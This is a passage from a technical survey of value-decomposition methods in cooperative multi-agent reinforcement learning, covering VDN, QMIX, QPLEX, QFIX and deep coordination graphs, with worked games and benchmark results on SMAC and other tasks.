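Each $\arg\max$ is a set, since several actions may tie. If two agents each have two equally good actions, all four combinations must be best joint actions, so the agents don't need a rule for breaking ties. Thirty agents with two actions each can now find the best joint action by comparing 30 pairs of numbers instead of a billion joint actions.

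The IGM condition can't always hold for the true Q-function. Suppose agent 1 sees which of two doors hides a reward, and agent 2 must open a door without seeing this. The best joint action depends on agent 1's observation, but agent 2's utility can't depend on it. Every method that satisfies IGM has this limit, however flexible its formula.

### VDN: the 2002 sum without edges

The simplest way to satisfy IGM is to add up the utilities. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced this method, known as VDN:

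$$Q(h,a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

This is the sum that Guestrin and colleagues used in 2002, with each scope reduced to one agent's action and history. VDN also keeps the shared-error update, but computes the value of the next state as the sum of the agents' separate maxima, $\sum_i \max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i,a'_i)$. Because this update corrects only the sum, each $Q_i$ is a utility rather than a value function, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

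The coordination graph has no edges, so the agents need neither elimination nor messages. Guestrin and colleagues had already used sums like this, for example with the single basis in SysAdmin. But their agents observed the state variables in their scopes, while VDN's agents may have to remember something they saw many steps ago. Each utility in VDN is therefore a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of the history at every step. As in deep Q-learning, Sunehag and colleagues trained the networks on stored experience and kept the targets steady by computing them with an older copy of the networks.

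The papers on VDN and its best-known successor, QMIX, do not describe either method as derived from the 2002 work. Sunehag and colleagues say only that VDN differs from coordination graphs because it needs just a team reward and learns the decomposition from experience. This contrast fits earlier methods with a separate reward for each agent better than it fits the 2002 update, which also uses only the total reward. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite Guestrin and colleagues for the term "utility function" and note that VDN and QMIX correspond to a "degenerate fully disconnected coordination graph".

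Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on small grid worlds with two players, who each saw only a 25-square window. In the Fetch task, the team earned 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when a player delivered it. Across seven tasks with ten runs each, every version of VDN did better than independent learners and better than a central learner with one output per joint action. Two players with eight actions each have only 64 joint actions, so the central learner didn't fail because there were too many. Sunehag and colleagues blame the "lazy agent" problem, in which one player learns something useful and the other then learns to do nothing, because its exploration gets in the way and lowers the team's reward. On the hardest Fetch map, VDN had this problem too, until the players shared network weights.

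In Fetch, each player's utility rose mainly before that player's own pickups and deliveries. Summing the utilities had therefore divided the credit sensibly, even though the reward did not identify which player had earned it.

Dropping the edges hurts the team in the four-agent example. If the team tries all sixteen joint actions equally often, the closest sum of utilities gives a value of 5.5 to every joint action in which agent 2 chooses 0, and 4.5 to the rest. The other three agents have no preference, because each of their actions is equally good on average. If they choose at random, the team earns 5.5 on average instead of 10. As the agents explore less, chance will break these ties. The team may then settle on the joint action worth 10 or on its rival worth 9, since the team earns less if any one agent deviates from either.

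### QMIX: any increasing combination

Agents can maximize separately even if the joint value isn't a sum. It is enough that raising one agent's utility never lowers the joint value. QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues first published in 2018, therefore uses

$$Q(h,a) = f_s\big(Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

If every agent picks the action with its highest utility, no other joint action can have a higher joint value. Another joint action may tie with it, so some definitions of IGM require only that the agents' choices be among the best joint actions.

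The function $f_s$ is a small neural network, called the mixing network, that takes the agents' utilities as input. Its weights can't be negative, so increasing an input to a layer never decreases that layer's outputs. Other networks compute these weights from the full state $s$ and take absolute values to keep them nonnegative. A change in the state can therefore either raise or lower the weight on each utility. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, increasing a state variable could never decrease the joint value. The agents don't need the mixing network after training.

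Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Switching to B adds 1 if the partner chooses A and 7 if the partner chooses B, so no sum of per-agent utilities can represent these rewards. QMIX can represent them exactly, because B is better whatever the partner chooses. Now suppose the reward for two As rises to 2. Each agent's best action then depends on its partner's, so no monotonic function of the utilities can represent the rewards. The closest fit wrongly gives 1.33 to each of the three poorer joint actions, but it gives 8 to the best one, so both agents still choose B.

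*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a game in which QMIX chooses wrongly. It is a variant of the game with a bonus of 32 that Son and colleagues used. Each cell shows the reward and, in parentheses, the value of the monotonic function with the smallest squared error when all joint actions are equally frequent.

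| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 (−8) | −12 (−8) | −12 (−8) |
| Agent 1: B | −12 (−8) | 3 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Agent 1: C | −12 (−8) | 0 (1) | 5 (5) |

The team chooses C and C and earns 5. A monotonic function could rank A and A highest, with a value of 8, but it would then have to give all the other joint actions the same value, −5. This would raise the mean squared error from 36.2 to 45.6.

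Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark they introduced in which each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only what is nearby. QMIX learned faster and won more often than VDN and independent learners, with the largest gains on the harder maps and with mixed unit types. Tao and colleagues explain why a monotonic function suits these battles. On one map, damage makes up 75% of the maximum return, and a single action by one unit changes the damage only slightly, so a small deviation from the best joint action rarely causes a large loss like the one in the table.

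### Weighted QMIX and QTRAN

Two changes to training can avoid QMIX's mistake in this game without a more flexible mixing formula. One gives less weight to errors in the values of poor joint actions, and the other stops requiring the utilities to reproduce those values.

Weighted QMIX, published in 2020, keeps the monotonic function but changes the loss to

$$\sum_{h,a} w(h,a)\,\big(Q(h,a) - y(h,a)\big)^2$$

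where $y$ is the target and $w$ is either 1 or a smaller number $\alpha$. One version gives full weight to the team's current choice and to every joint action that looks better. Another, which Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use as a baseline, gives full weight wherever the function underestimates the target. The targets come from an additional network that can represent any joint Q-function, so training costs more. In Tao and colleagues' game with $\alpha = 0.1$, the first version no longer abandons the best joint action once the agents have found it. The utilities still combine monotonically, and Baisero and colleagues point out that the theory behind the method assumes full observation.

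QTRAN also trains an unrestricted joint Q-function, alongside a sum of utilities. The sum doesn't have to equal the joint value everywhere. If $\bar a$ is the joint action that the utilities select, the conditions are

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,\bar a_i) = Q(h,\bar a), \qquad \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) \ge Q(h,a) \ \text{ for every other } a$$

These guarantee that $\bar a$ is best, since any other joint action's value is at most its sum, which is at most the sum for $\bar a$. In the game above, each agent can have a utility of 4 for A and 3 for B or C. The sums are then 8 for two As, 7 for one and 6 for none. The sum equals the reward for the best joint action and exceeds the reward for each of the others.

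QTRAN can therefore handle far more joint Q-functions than QMIX. But there is one condition per joint action, and enforcing them all exactly would take too much computation, so Son and colleagues instead add penalties for violations to the training loss. According to Rashid and colleagues, this loss is hard to optimize in practice, and QTRAN does poorly on complex tasks such as SMAC.

### QPLEX and QFIX: every function that satisfies IGM

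QPLEX, which Jianhao Wang and colleagues published in 2021, builds IGM into the formula without limiting the joint values any further. It splits each utility into the value of the agent's best action, $V_i(h_i) = \max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, and an advantage, $A_i(h_i,a_i) = Q_i(h_i,a_i) - V_i(h_i)$. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The joint value is

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_i \big[w_i(h)V_i(h_i) + b_i(h)\big] + \sum_i \lambda_i(h,a)\,w_i(h)\,A_i(h_i,a_i)$$

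with positive weights $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$. Since $\lambda_i$ may depend on the whole joint action, the formula can lower each poor joint action's value by any amount.

Baisero and colleagues showed that most of this machinery is unnecessary. The simplest version of their method, QFIX, is

$$Q(h,a) = w(h,a)\sum_i A_i(h_i,a_i) + b(h), \qquad w(h,a) > 0$$

The function $b(h)$ is the value of the best joint action, and $w$ can freely set how far the value of every other joint action falls below it. In the game above, let $b = 8$, and let each agent's advantage be 0 for A and −1 for B or C. If only one agent chooses A, the advantages add up to −1, and a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both choose B, the advantages add up to −2, and a weight of 2.5 gives 8 − 5 = 3. Weights of 4 and 1.5 give the remaining rewards in the same way.

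QPLEX and QFIX can both represent every joint Q-function that satisfies IGM, subject to a technical condition on the functions, if their weights depend on the joint history. Many implementations use the current state instead. Baisero and colleagues note that these versions are not guaranteed to represent every such function, although they often perform well.

QFIX can extend any method that already satisfies IGM. The experiments use an additive form, called Q+FIX:

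$$Q(h,a) = Q_0(h,a) + w(h,a)\,A_0(h,a) + b(h), \qquad w(h,a) > -1$$

Here $Q_0$ is the joint value from VDN or QMIX, and $A_0$ is how far $Q_0$ falls below its maximum. The formula can represent exactly the same functions as the plain form of QFIX, but Baisero and colleagues report that it performs significantly better. How well a network learns evidently depends on more than which functions it can represent.

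They tested three versions of Q+FIX on SMACv2, a harder variant of SMAC that randomizes the unit types. The nine scenarios combined three StarCraft races with teams of 5, 10 and 20 units on each side, with five runs per scenario. The versions based on VDN and QMIX generally did better than the methods they extended. QPLEX did very well in four scenarios, fell behind in three and was unstable in the other two. Averaged over all the scenarios, the Q+FIX versions did slightly better than QPLEX, with or without extreme runs. The baselines' final results may depend on tuning, so the small lead over QPLEX is less informative than the sizes of the mixing networks.

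| Mixing network | Parameters, 5 against 5 | Parameters, 10 against 10 | Parameters, 20 against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 36,000–38,000 | 79,000–83,000 | 194,000–201,000 |
| QPLEX | 126,000–135,000 | 308,000–326,000 | 846,000–882,000 |
| Q+FIX on VDN | 19,000–20,000 | 48,000–50,000 | 133,000–138,000 |
| Q+FIX on QMIX | 50,000–54,000 | 169,000–180,000 | 708,000–743,000 |

Q+FIX on VDN matched or exceeded QPLEX overall with less than a sixth as many mixing parameters, so the gain doesn't come from a larger network. In Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare meals together, the version based on QMIX was the best of those tested on the three harder kitchens, with 20 runs each. The baselines there included VDN and QMIX but not QPLEX.

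### When the estimates don't settle

A function class that is too small can do worse than give inaccurate values. It can make the values grow without limit. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Every step earns 1, and the episode ends if both choose B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a team that avoids this earns a discounted total of 10. Let $V$ be VDN's current estimate for the best joint action. The targets are $1 + 0.9V$ for the three joint actions that continue the episode and 1 for the one that ends it. If all four are equally frequent in the data, the closest sum of utilities gives two As a value of

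$$1 + \tfrac{5}{4}\times 0.9V = 1 + 1.125V$$

This becomes the next $V$. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 10 in the seventh round and reaches about 2,900 after fifty.

Whether the estimate settles depends on the data as well as the formula. If each agent chooses B with probability $q$, independently of the other, the factor is $0.9(1+q^2)$, which is below 1 when $q$ is less than a third. If the agents choose A but explore at random 5% of the time, they choose B 2.5% of the time and the estimate settles at 10.06. QMIX would also avoid the problem, because A is always at least as good as B and a monotonic function can represent the targets exactly.

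### Why a rich function class isn't enough

QPLEX and QFIX can represent the rewards in the 3×3 game perfectly, but training may still not find the best joint action. Tao and colleagues explain this with what they call stable points. In most of these methods, part of the training loss depends on the joint action that the agents currently prefer. A joint action is a stable point if the agents still prefer it after training minimizes the resulting loss. Earlier analyses covered the case where the agents initially prefer the best joint action, but training usually starts elsewhere.

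Suppose QPLEX is learning the 3×3 game and both agents currently prefer C, which earns 5. The formula allows no joint action a higher value than the current favorite, so QPLEX can't value two As at 8 and two Cs at 5. If all joint actions are equally frequent, the best fit values both pairs at 6.5 and every other joint action correctly. In this fit, the weight on the advantages for two As shrinks to zero. The error reaches the utilities through that weight, so the agents receive no signal to switch. They can get stuck on two Bs, worth 3, in the same way. Tao and colleagues also found a game in which QPLEX can get stuck at two such points, although QMIX easily finds the optimum.

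This analysis doesn't directly apply to the usual software. According to Baisero and colleagues, QPLEX as implemented blocks gradients through the weighted advantages, and Q+FIX does the same. The error then reaches the utilities directly through their plain sum. In the trap at two Cs, it would raise the utility of A and lower that of C, so the agents could escape. Baisero and colleagues don't claim to fully understand why blocking this path helps, but they suspect that it prevents harmful effects on the gradients. This example fits that explanation.

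Weighted QMIX can have the opposite problem, where the best joint action isn't stable. Suppose agent 2 can play safe, which earns 3 whatever agent 1 does, or take a risk, which earns 4 if agent 1 chooses A and −10 if it chooses B. The best joint action is for agent 1 to choose A and agent 2 to take the risk. Assume the team has found it, so it has a weight of 1 and the other three have a weight of $\alpha$.

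If agent 2's utility favors the risk, a monotonic function can't rank the risk below safety when agent 1 chooses B. Its best fit values both at −3.5, which adds $84.5\alpha$ to the loss. If the utility favors safety instead, the function only has to give the rewards of 4 and 3 the same value, which adds less than $\alpha$. Agent 2 therefore goes back to playing safe, however small $\alpha$ is.

#### Several rounds of decomposition

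Tao and colleagues propose running the decomposition several times for each decision. After each round, the method subtracts the value of the joint action just found from all the joint values and sets negative results to zero. In the 3×3 game, the first round finds two Cs, worth 5. The second round's targets are 3 for two As and 0 for everything else, which a monotonic function can represent exactly. They prove that each round improves on the last until the team reaches the best joint action, provided the fit is ideal and exploration is rare and centrally coordinated.

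In one test, eight predators earned a reward of 10 when at least two of them captured a prey together. Without a penalty for trying alone, all the methods learned to hunt. As the penalty rose to 5, the existing methods increasingly avoided capturing anything and ended with returns near zero, while the new method did best at every penalty level. On SMAC, the new method was best or tied for best on six maps, compared with three for QMIX and one for QPLEX.

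It is less decentralized than the methods it outperforms, because each agent has to know the joint action from the previous round and a joint Q-network has to check whether the new joint action is better. Tao and colleagues describe this as a form of communication over several rounds.

#### When the best joint action changes

Jo and colleagues test whether a method that has found the best joint action can switch when the rewards change. Two agents earn 8 for choosing A together, 7 for B and 6 for C. After training has converged, the rewards for A and C are swapped. QMIX fails both before and after the swap, and weighted QMIX fails to switch to C. Ordinary training poses a similar problem, because the estimated value of each joint action changes as the team learns what to do afterwards. On one SMAC map, moving away looks best early on and attacking looks best later.

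S2Q trains several QMIX-style functions at once. The first learns the best joint action. The second has the same targets, except that the value of that joint action is strongly reduced, so it learns the second-best one, and so on. During training, the team usually tries the joint action with the highest estimated value but sometimes tries one of the alternatives, so it can detect when an alternative has become better. After training, the agents use only the first function.

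The table shows the average share of battles won on six hard SMAC maps, with three functions and five runs per map.

| Method | Battles won |
|---|---|
| S2Q | 73.4% |
| S2Q, always using the first function | 55.2% |
| S2Q, choosing among the functions uniformly at random | 48.1% |
| S2Q, each agent choosing a function separately | 46.2% |
| QMIX | 43.9% |

Most of the gain disappears if the agents don't agree on which function to use, because they then mix parts of different plans. In the full method, the agents communicate during training so that they all choose the same function.

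### Choosing who talks to whom

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, apply QMIX to teams of language models that solve problems together. The actions aren't words or answers. In each round, each agent picks one of six ways to communicate:

- work alone
- send its output to everyone
- query one other agent
- collect the outputs of all the others
- pass its output to the next agent for checking
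- debate with one partner

The combined choices determine which agents exchange messages in that round. The language models then do the reasoning, and after two or three rounds a final model combines their outputs into an answer. The reward is weighted accuracy minus a penalty for the amount of text the models process, so the agents have an incentive not to exchange messages when a problem is easy.

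Each team had three agents, and Jiang and colleagues trained on only 15 problems each in coding, reasoning and mathematics. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS:120B, the teams averaged 72.7% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for the best competing framework, AutoGen, and 48.7% for the model alone. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, they averaged 66.9%, compared with 64.9% for the best competitor. On a set of reasoning questions, the team used 112,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), while most other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.7 million.

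The smaller differences come from very few questions. On the first 250 multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, the difference between 20.8% and 19.2% is four correct answers. Jiang and colleagues tested robustness by replacing one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, while some other methods lost 10 points. The test had only 70 questions, so these drops correspond to two and seven answers.

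Three agents with six actions each have only 216 joint actions per round, few enough for a single network to score directly. QMIX's advantage here is that the agents can choose separately. But whether an agent should start a debate may depend on what its partner is about to do in the same round, and the monotonic function QMIX uses can't represent that dependence.

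## Coordination graphs with neural networks

A payoff function over two agents' actions can represent how the value of starting a debate depends on what the partner does in the same round. Kok and Vlassis stored these functions as tables, with a separate table for each pair of agents and separate entries for each local state, so their method suited only small problems. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) replaced the tables with one neural network shared by all pairs.

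### Deep Coordination Graphs

As in VDN, a recurrent network summarizes each agent's history as a list of numbers, $h_i$. The joint value is then

$$Q(h,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f^v(a_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in\mathcal{E}} \big[f^e(a_i,a_j \mid h_i,h_j) + f^e(a_j,a_i \mid h_j,h_i)\big]$$

The utility $f^v$ rates one agent's action, the payoff $f^e$ rates the actions of two agents that share an edge, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of edges. The formula averages each payoff over both orders of the two agents, so the result doesn't depend on which comes first. Without edges, only the utilities remain, and the method becomes VDN apart from the constant factor $1/n$.

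All agents share the weights of the recurrent network and of $f^v$, and all pairs share the weights of $f^e$. With separate payoff functions, each of the 28 pairs in a team of eight agents would have to learn from its own experience which actions work well together. Sharing weights lets one pair's success change the estimates for every pair in a similar situation. Pairs can still behave differently because each pair's payoffs depend on the two agents' histories.

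The number of joint actions per pair can also be a problem. A StarCraft unit that faces eight enemies has 13 actions, so a pair has 169 combinations. Each training step corrects only the combination that the pair actually chose, and many of the 169 outputs go uncorrected for long periods. Böhmer and colleagues therefore approximate the payoff matrix by a sum of $K$ products:

$$f^e(a_i,a_j \mid h_i,h_j) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k(a_i \mid h_i,h_j)\,\bar f_k(a_j \mid h_i,h_j)$$

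With $K=1$, the network needs 26 outputs instead of 169, which can be enough. In the game of Son and colleagues, for example, the utilities can represent the penalty for each choice of A, and a single product can represent the bonus for choosing it together.

The team uses max-plus both to act and to train. During training, max-plus finds the best joint action at the next step, and an older copy of the network computes that action's value for the target. The training error changes the utilities and payoffs but doesn't flow back through the messages, which only select a joint action. As in the anytime version of max-plus, the program computes the true total after each round of messages and keeps the best joint action so far.

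### Where the edges help

Böhmer and colleagues first tested the method on a hunting task designed to cause relative overgeneralization. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each agent sees only the 25 squares around it. If two agents next to a prey both try to catch it, the team earns 10, and the prey and both hunters leave the grid. The team can therefore earn at most 40. If an agent tries alone, the team receives a penalty.

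Without a penalty, the complete graph, with all 28 edges, did no better than VDN. As the penalty grew, VDN became unreliable, and it failed completely once the penalty reached 1.5, while the complete graph still converged to the best possible return. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent learners all ended with a return of zero. QTRAN could learn the task but needed more experience, because its joint Q-function has to cover nearly 1.7 million joint actions.

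A coordination graph with the same 28 edges but separate payoff functions learned very slowly, so the edges alone were not enough. A version of the new method without shared weights also failed. Replacing the 36 payoff outputs for each pair of agents with one to four products made learning much faster without noticeably changing the final result.

Graphs with fewer edges gave inconsistent results. On line, ring and star graphs, some runs came close to the best return and others ended at zero. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches happened to involve agents that shared no edge. On a line of eight agents, 21 of the 28 possible pairs have no payoff function. If these pairs make the first catches, the utilities have to represent the reward, along with the penalties for failed attempts. The agents then stop trying to catch prey, so the pairs that do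 share an edge never learn that trying can bring a reward.

### StarCraft, where they mostly didn't

Full payoff matrices performed poorly in StarCraft, so Böhmer and colleagues replaced each pair's matrix with a single product in their tests on six battle maps. On almost all of these maps, the complete graph performed about as well as VDN.

A version of the coordination graph with an extra term based on the full state, used only in training, clearly beat QMIX on MMM2, a map in the benchmark's hardest category. VDN with the same extra term did just as well there, so this result doesn't show that the edges helped. The two versions differed on only one map, an easy one. QMIX was better on a map with three agents, perhaps because its flexible mixing helps so few agents more than payoffs do.

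Böhmer and colleagues conclude that these StarCraft battles probably don't cause much relative overgeneralization. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' observation that one unit's mistake usually changes the damage only slightly. The StarCraft results do show that adding payoffs and messages needn't slow learning.

### Where the graph comes from

A complete graph requires no knowledge of the task, but it has the most cycles, which complicates max-plus. A fixed sparse graph makes maximization easier, but it can leave out the pair of agents that needs to coordinate, as in the hunting task. Several later methods therefore choose the graph according to the situation.

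Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, infer a graph by attention. For every pair of agents, a small network computes a weight between 0 and 1 from what the two agents observe, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Each agent's summary is then mixed with the others' in proportion to these weights:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(M H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

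Here each row of $H$ describes one agent, $M$ contains the attention weights, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. After a few such layers, the program adds the result to the original summaries. It has no payoff functions to maximize, so this is a coordination graph only in a loose sense. The edges control how information flows between agents, and ordinary policy-gradient training sets their strength. In a similar hunting task, agents gave more weight to distant teammates as the penalty for hunting alone increased.

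The learned weights improved results in a traffic simulation in which cars must cross several junctions without colliding, though each sees only one square around it. In the hardest version, with the graph used only during training, 82.2% of runs succeeded. Replacing the learned weights with equal weights for all cars lowered this to 72.0%, close to the 69.4% for a team trained without a graph.

The payoffs can also indicate which edges to keep. In 2022 Tonghan Wang and colleagues proposed context-aware sparse graphs, which score each edge by how much its payoff varies. For each action of one agent, they compute the payoff's variance over the other agent's actions, then take the largest variance as the score. If the score is low, neither agent loses much by ignoring the edge.

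In the four-agent example from earlier, the edge between agents 3 and 4 has a score of 1, and the other three edges have scores of 2.25. Removing the weakest edge turns the square into a chain, on which max-plus is exact. The best joint action on the chain is (0,0,1,1), the same as on the full graph. The two won't always match, and early in training the scores depend on payoffs the network has barely learned.

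Yang and colleagues proved that even approximate maximization is hard on dense graphs. Their method, self-organized polynomial-time graphs, allows only graphs on which exact maximization is quick, such as trees or separate pairs, and lets the team switch between them as the situation changes. A tree of eight agents has seven edges and a division into pairs has four, so any one such graph leaves out most interactions. But eight hunters need only four pairs at a time, provided that the right hunters are paired. The sum in each state is less expressive, but the method is certain to find a joint action that maximizes it.

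### Combining payoffs nonlinearly

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, keep the complete graph but stop adding up the payoffs. A mixing network $f_s$, whose weights depend on the state, combines them with the utilities:

$$Q = f_s(q_1,\dots,q_n,\,q_{12},q_{13},\dots)$$

A two-step game for four agents illustrates the benefit. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two versions of the second step the team will play. In one version, the team receives a reward of 7 whatever it does, and in the other, the reward depends on how many agents choose action B.

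| Agents that choose B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Value learned by Deep Coordination Graphs | 1.32 | −0.89 | −0.77 | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| Value learned by the nonlinear version | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 8.02 |

As in the Platonia dilemma, a sum of pair functions can only be quadratic, here in the number of Bs, and no quadratic fits these rewards. When all joint actions are equally frequent, the closest fit gives four Bs a value of 5.71, near the 5.89 that the network learned. The pairwise sum still ranks four Bs first, but its low estimate causes a mistake one step earlier, when agent 1 compares about 5.9 with the safe 7 and chooses the safe option. The nonlinear version learns the correct choice.

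Max-plus can't maximize a nonlinear function directly. Kang and colleagues therefore use hidden units that compute $\max(z, \alpha z)$ for an input $z$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so each unit has a slope of either 1 or $\alpha$. Once all the slopes are fixed, the network becomes a weighted sum, which max-plus can handle.

Using the wrong slope for a unit can only lower that unit's output, and it can't raise the network's output because the weights after the first layer can't be negative. The true value of a joint action is therefore the largest value that any combination of slopes gives it. The program can run max-plus once for each combination and take the best result. This takes eight runs with three hidden units and 1,024 with ten.

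A faster method starts with all slopes at 1 and uses max-plus to find the best joint action. It then computes the slopes that this joint action produces and repeats the search with them until they no longer change. The value never falls, but the search may stop at a local optimum. In the experiments, this method cut running time by 50–65% with little loss of value. Both guarantees assume that max-plus finds the best joint action in each run, which isn't certain on a complete graph.

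On a benchmark of classic coordination problems, with five runs per task, the nonlinear version generally did better than Deep Coordination Graphs and QMIX.

### Replying to some of the others' actions

Variable elimination produces a list of replies for each agent. In the four-agent example, agent 2 replies to agent 1, agent 3 to agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 to agents 2 and 3. Ding, Tang and Jing let agents learn such replies directly in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An action dependency graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the second sees the first one's action before choosing its own. The arrows can't form a cycle, because agents in a cycle would wait for each other forever.

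Number the agents in the order in which they choose. Ding and colleagues require that each agent $i$ see the actions of the following agents:

$$N_d(i) = N_c(\{i, i+1, \dots, n\})$$

The right side contains every agent before $i$ that shares an edge of the coordination graph with $i$ or any agent after $i$. The theorem assumes that all agents observe the full state and that a sum over the edges represents the policy's Q-function exactly. Under these assumptions, the team's policy is globally optimal if no agent can improve any of its replies while the others keep theirs.

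The replies in the four-agent example have this form. In a ring of thirty agents with two actions each, an agent needs to see at most two earlier actions, so it has at most four cases to learn. If every agent saw all the earlier actions, the last would have 2²⁹ cases to learn, or about 537 million.

With the wrong arrows, three agents in a line can get stuck at a suboptimal outcome. Suppose the team earns 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1, and no agent can improve on 1.2 by changing its action alone. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action and agent 3 sees agent 2's, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow. If agent 2 instead sees both neighbors' actions, agent 1's switch changes agent 2's reply but leaves agent 3 at 1, so the team can remain at 1.2.

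In small games built to have several such traps, teams with the required arrows found the optimum, while independent agents often didn't. The advantage was marginal on a 3 × 3 road network with nine learning traffic signals, each observing its own intersection. In ten runs on the StarCraft map MMM2, adding a sparse set of arrows to QMIX improved its performance, but adding every possible arrow made it worse than ordinary QMIX. This suggests unnecessary dependencies make learning harder.

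Deep Coordination Graphs did poorly on this map with the same sparse graph. Ding and colleagues suggest that max-plus loses accuracy when a graph has fewer edges, but Kok and Vlassis found the opposite. Missing payoffs are a more likely cause, because Ding and colleagues had to invent a graph for the battle. Sparse graphs were also already unreliable in the hunting task.

### A separate cost for each pair

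If a designer puts a collision penalty into the reward, training fixes how the team trades safety against its main goal. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues instead give each pair two local Q-functions, one for covering landmarks and one for collisions, and combine them only when the team acts:

$$Q_{\text{aug}} = Q_{\text{prim}} + \lambda\, Q_{\text{cost}}$$

Suppose action A has a primary value of 10 and a cost value of −5, while action B has 9 and −1. The pair prefers A if $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and B if $\lambda$ is higher. An operator can therefore make a trained team more cautious by raising $\lambda$, without retraining it.

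The paper traces the largest error of the learned sum to four sources:

$$\max_{x,a}\big|\hat Q(x,a) - Q^*(x,a)\big| \le \epsilon_{\text{NN}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{MS}} + \beta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{NN}}$ measures the limits of the neural network, $C/\sqrt{m}$ measures the effect of having only $m$ samples (with $C$ a constant), $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ measures mistakes in message passing, and $\beta$ measures what a sum over pairs can't represent. The bound assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, which is true here because colliding agents pass through each other.

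The error $\beta$ is zero if no two pairs share an agent. In a complete graph with three or more agents, pairs do overlap, and the training rule adds to the error by valuing the next step for each pair at that pair's own best actions. Russell and Zimdars had warned against using separate maxima in this way. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues count this error under $\beta$ in one proof and under $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ in another, so the bound is more useful as a list of things to check than for attributing a measured error.

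The table gives results for three agents, averaged over two training runs. For each older method, it shows the setting with the best coverage.

| Method | Colliding pairs per step | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two Q-functions, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.0055 | 47.6% |
| Two Q-functions, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.0037 | 46.2% |
| Deep Coordination Graphs | 0.0322 | 24.2% |
| Independent learners | 0.0519 | 20.6% |
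| QMIX | 0.0052 | 7.8% |

The paper's main text reports coverage of 70–82% for $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1, but its detailed results give 46–47% for values from 0.05 to 0.2.

Most of the advantage over Deep Coordination Graphs already appears at $\lambda = 0$, where the cost term has no effect. This advantage may come from the training reward, which credits each pair with the coverage that would be lost without its members. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 cuts collisions by a third with little loss of coverage. With $\lambda = 1$, the chance that a given pair is colliding stays at 0.1–0.2% as the team grows from three agents to ten, although the simulation also shrinks the agents in the larger teams.

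### Can independent agents send exactly two drones?

*Action-Graph Policies* argues that independent choice itself limits a team, however good its value function. In its motivating example, exactly two of five drones must climb. If each climbs independently with probability $p$, the chance of success is

$$\binom{5}{2}p^2(1-p)^3$$

This peaks at 0.3456 when $p = 0.4$. The paper concludes that even the best independent policies fail about 65% of the time.

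The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on all five drones using the same probability. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team succeeds every time without any communication. The figure is therefore a limit only for indistinguishable drones. Designers often remove this limit by including each agent's identifying number in its network's input, as Böhmer and colleagues did.

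The paper's main experiment is harder because the agents that should act change from round to round. Each of six agents sees a private random number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the others don't. An agent can't tell from its own number whether it is one of those two. If each agent acts whenever its number exceeds 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time.

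An action-graph policy has a node for every action of every agent. Attention layers exchange information among all the nodes, and each agent receives a summary before they all choose at once. Agents using this policy succeeded 95.7% of the time. The abstract gives success rates of 10–25% for other methods, but in this game their rates ranged from 23.2% for QMIX to 45.0% for Deep Coordination Graphs. The paper attributes results above 32.9% partly to chance and to centralized training. A simpler explanation for Deep Coordination Graphs is that its agents exchange messages that depend on their private numbers, so the 32.9% limit doesn't apply to them.

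The new method's success probably also comes from shared information. Its nodes encode what each agent observes, so an agent can learn from the summaries how its number compares with the others'. The agents still choose independently once they have the summaries. Five drones with identical inputs would receive identical summaries, and if they chose at random, the same limit of 0.3456 would apply.

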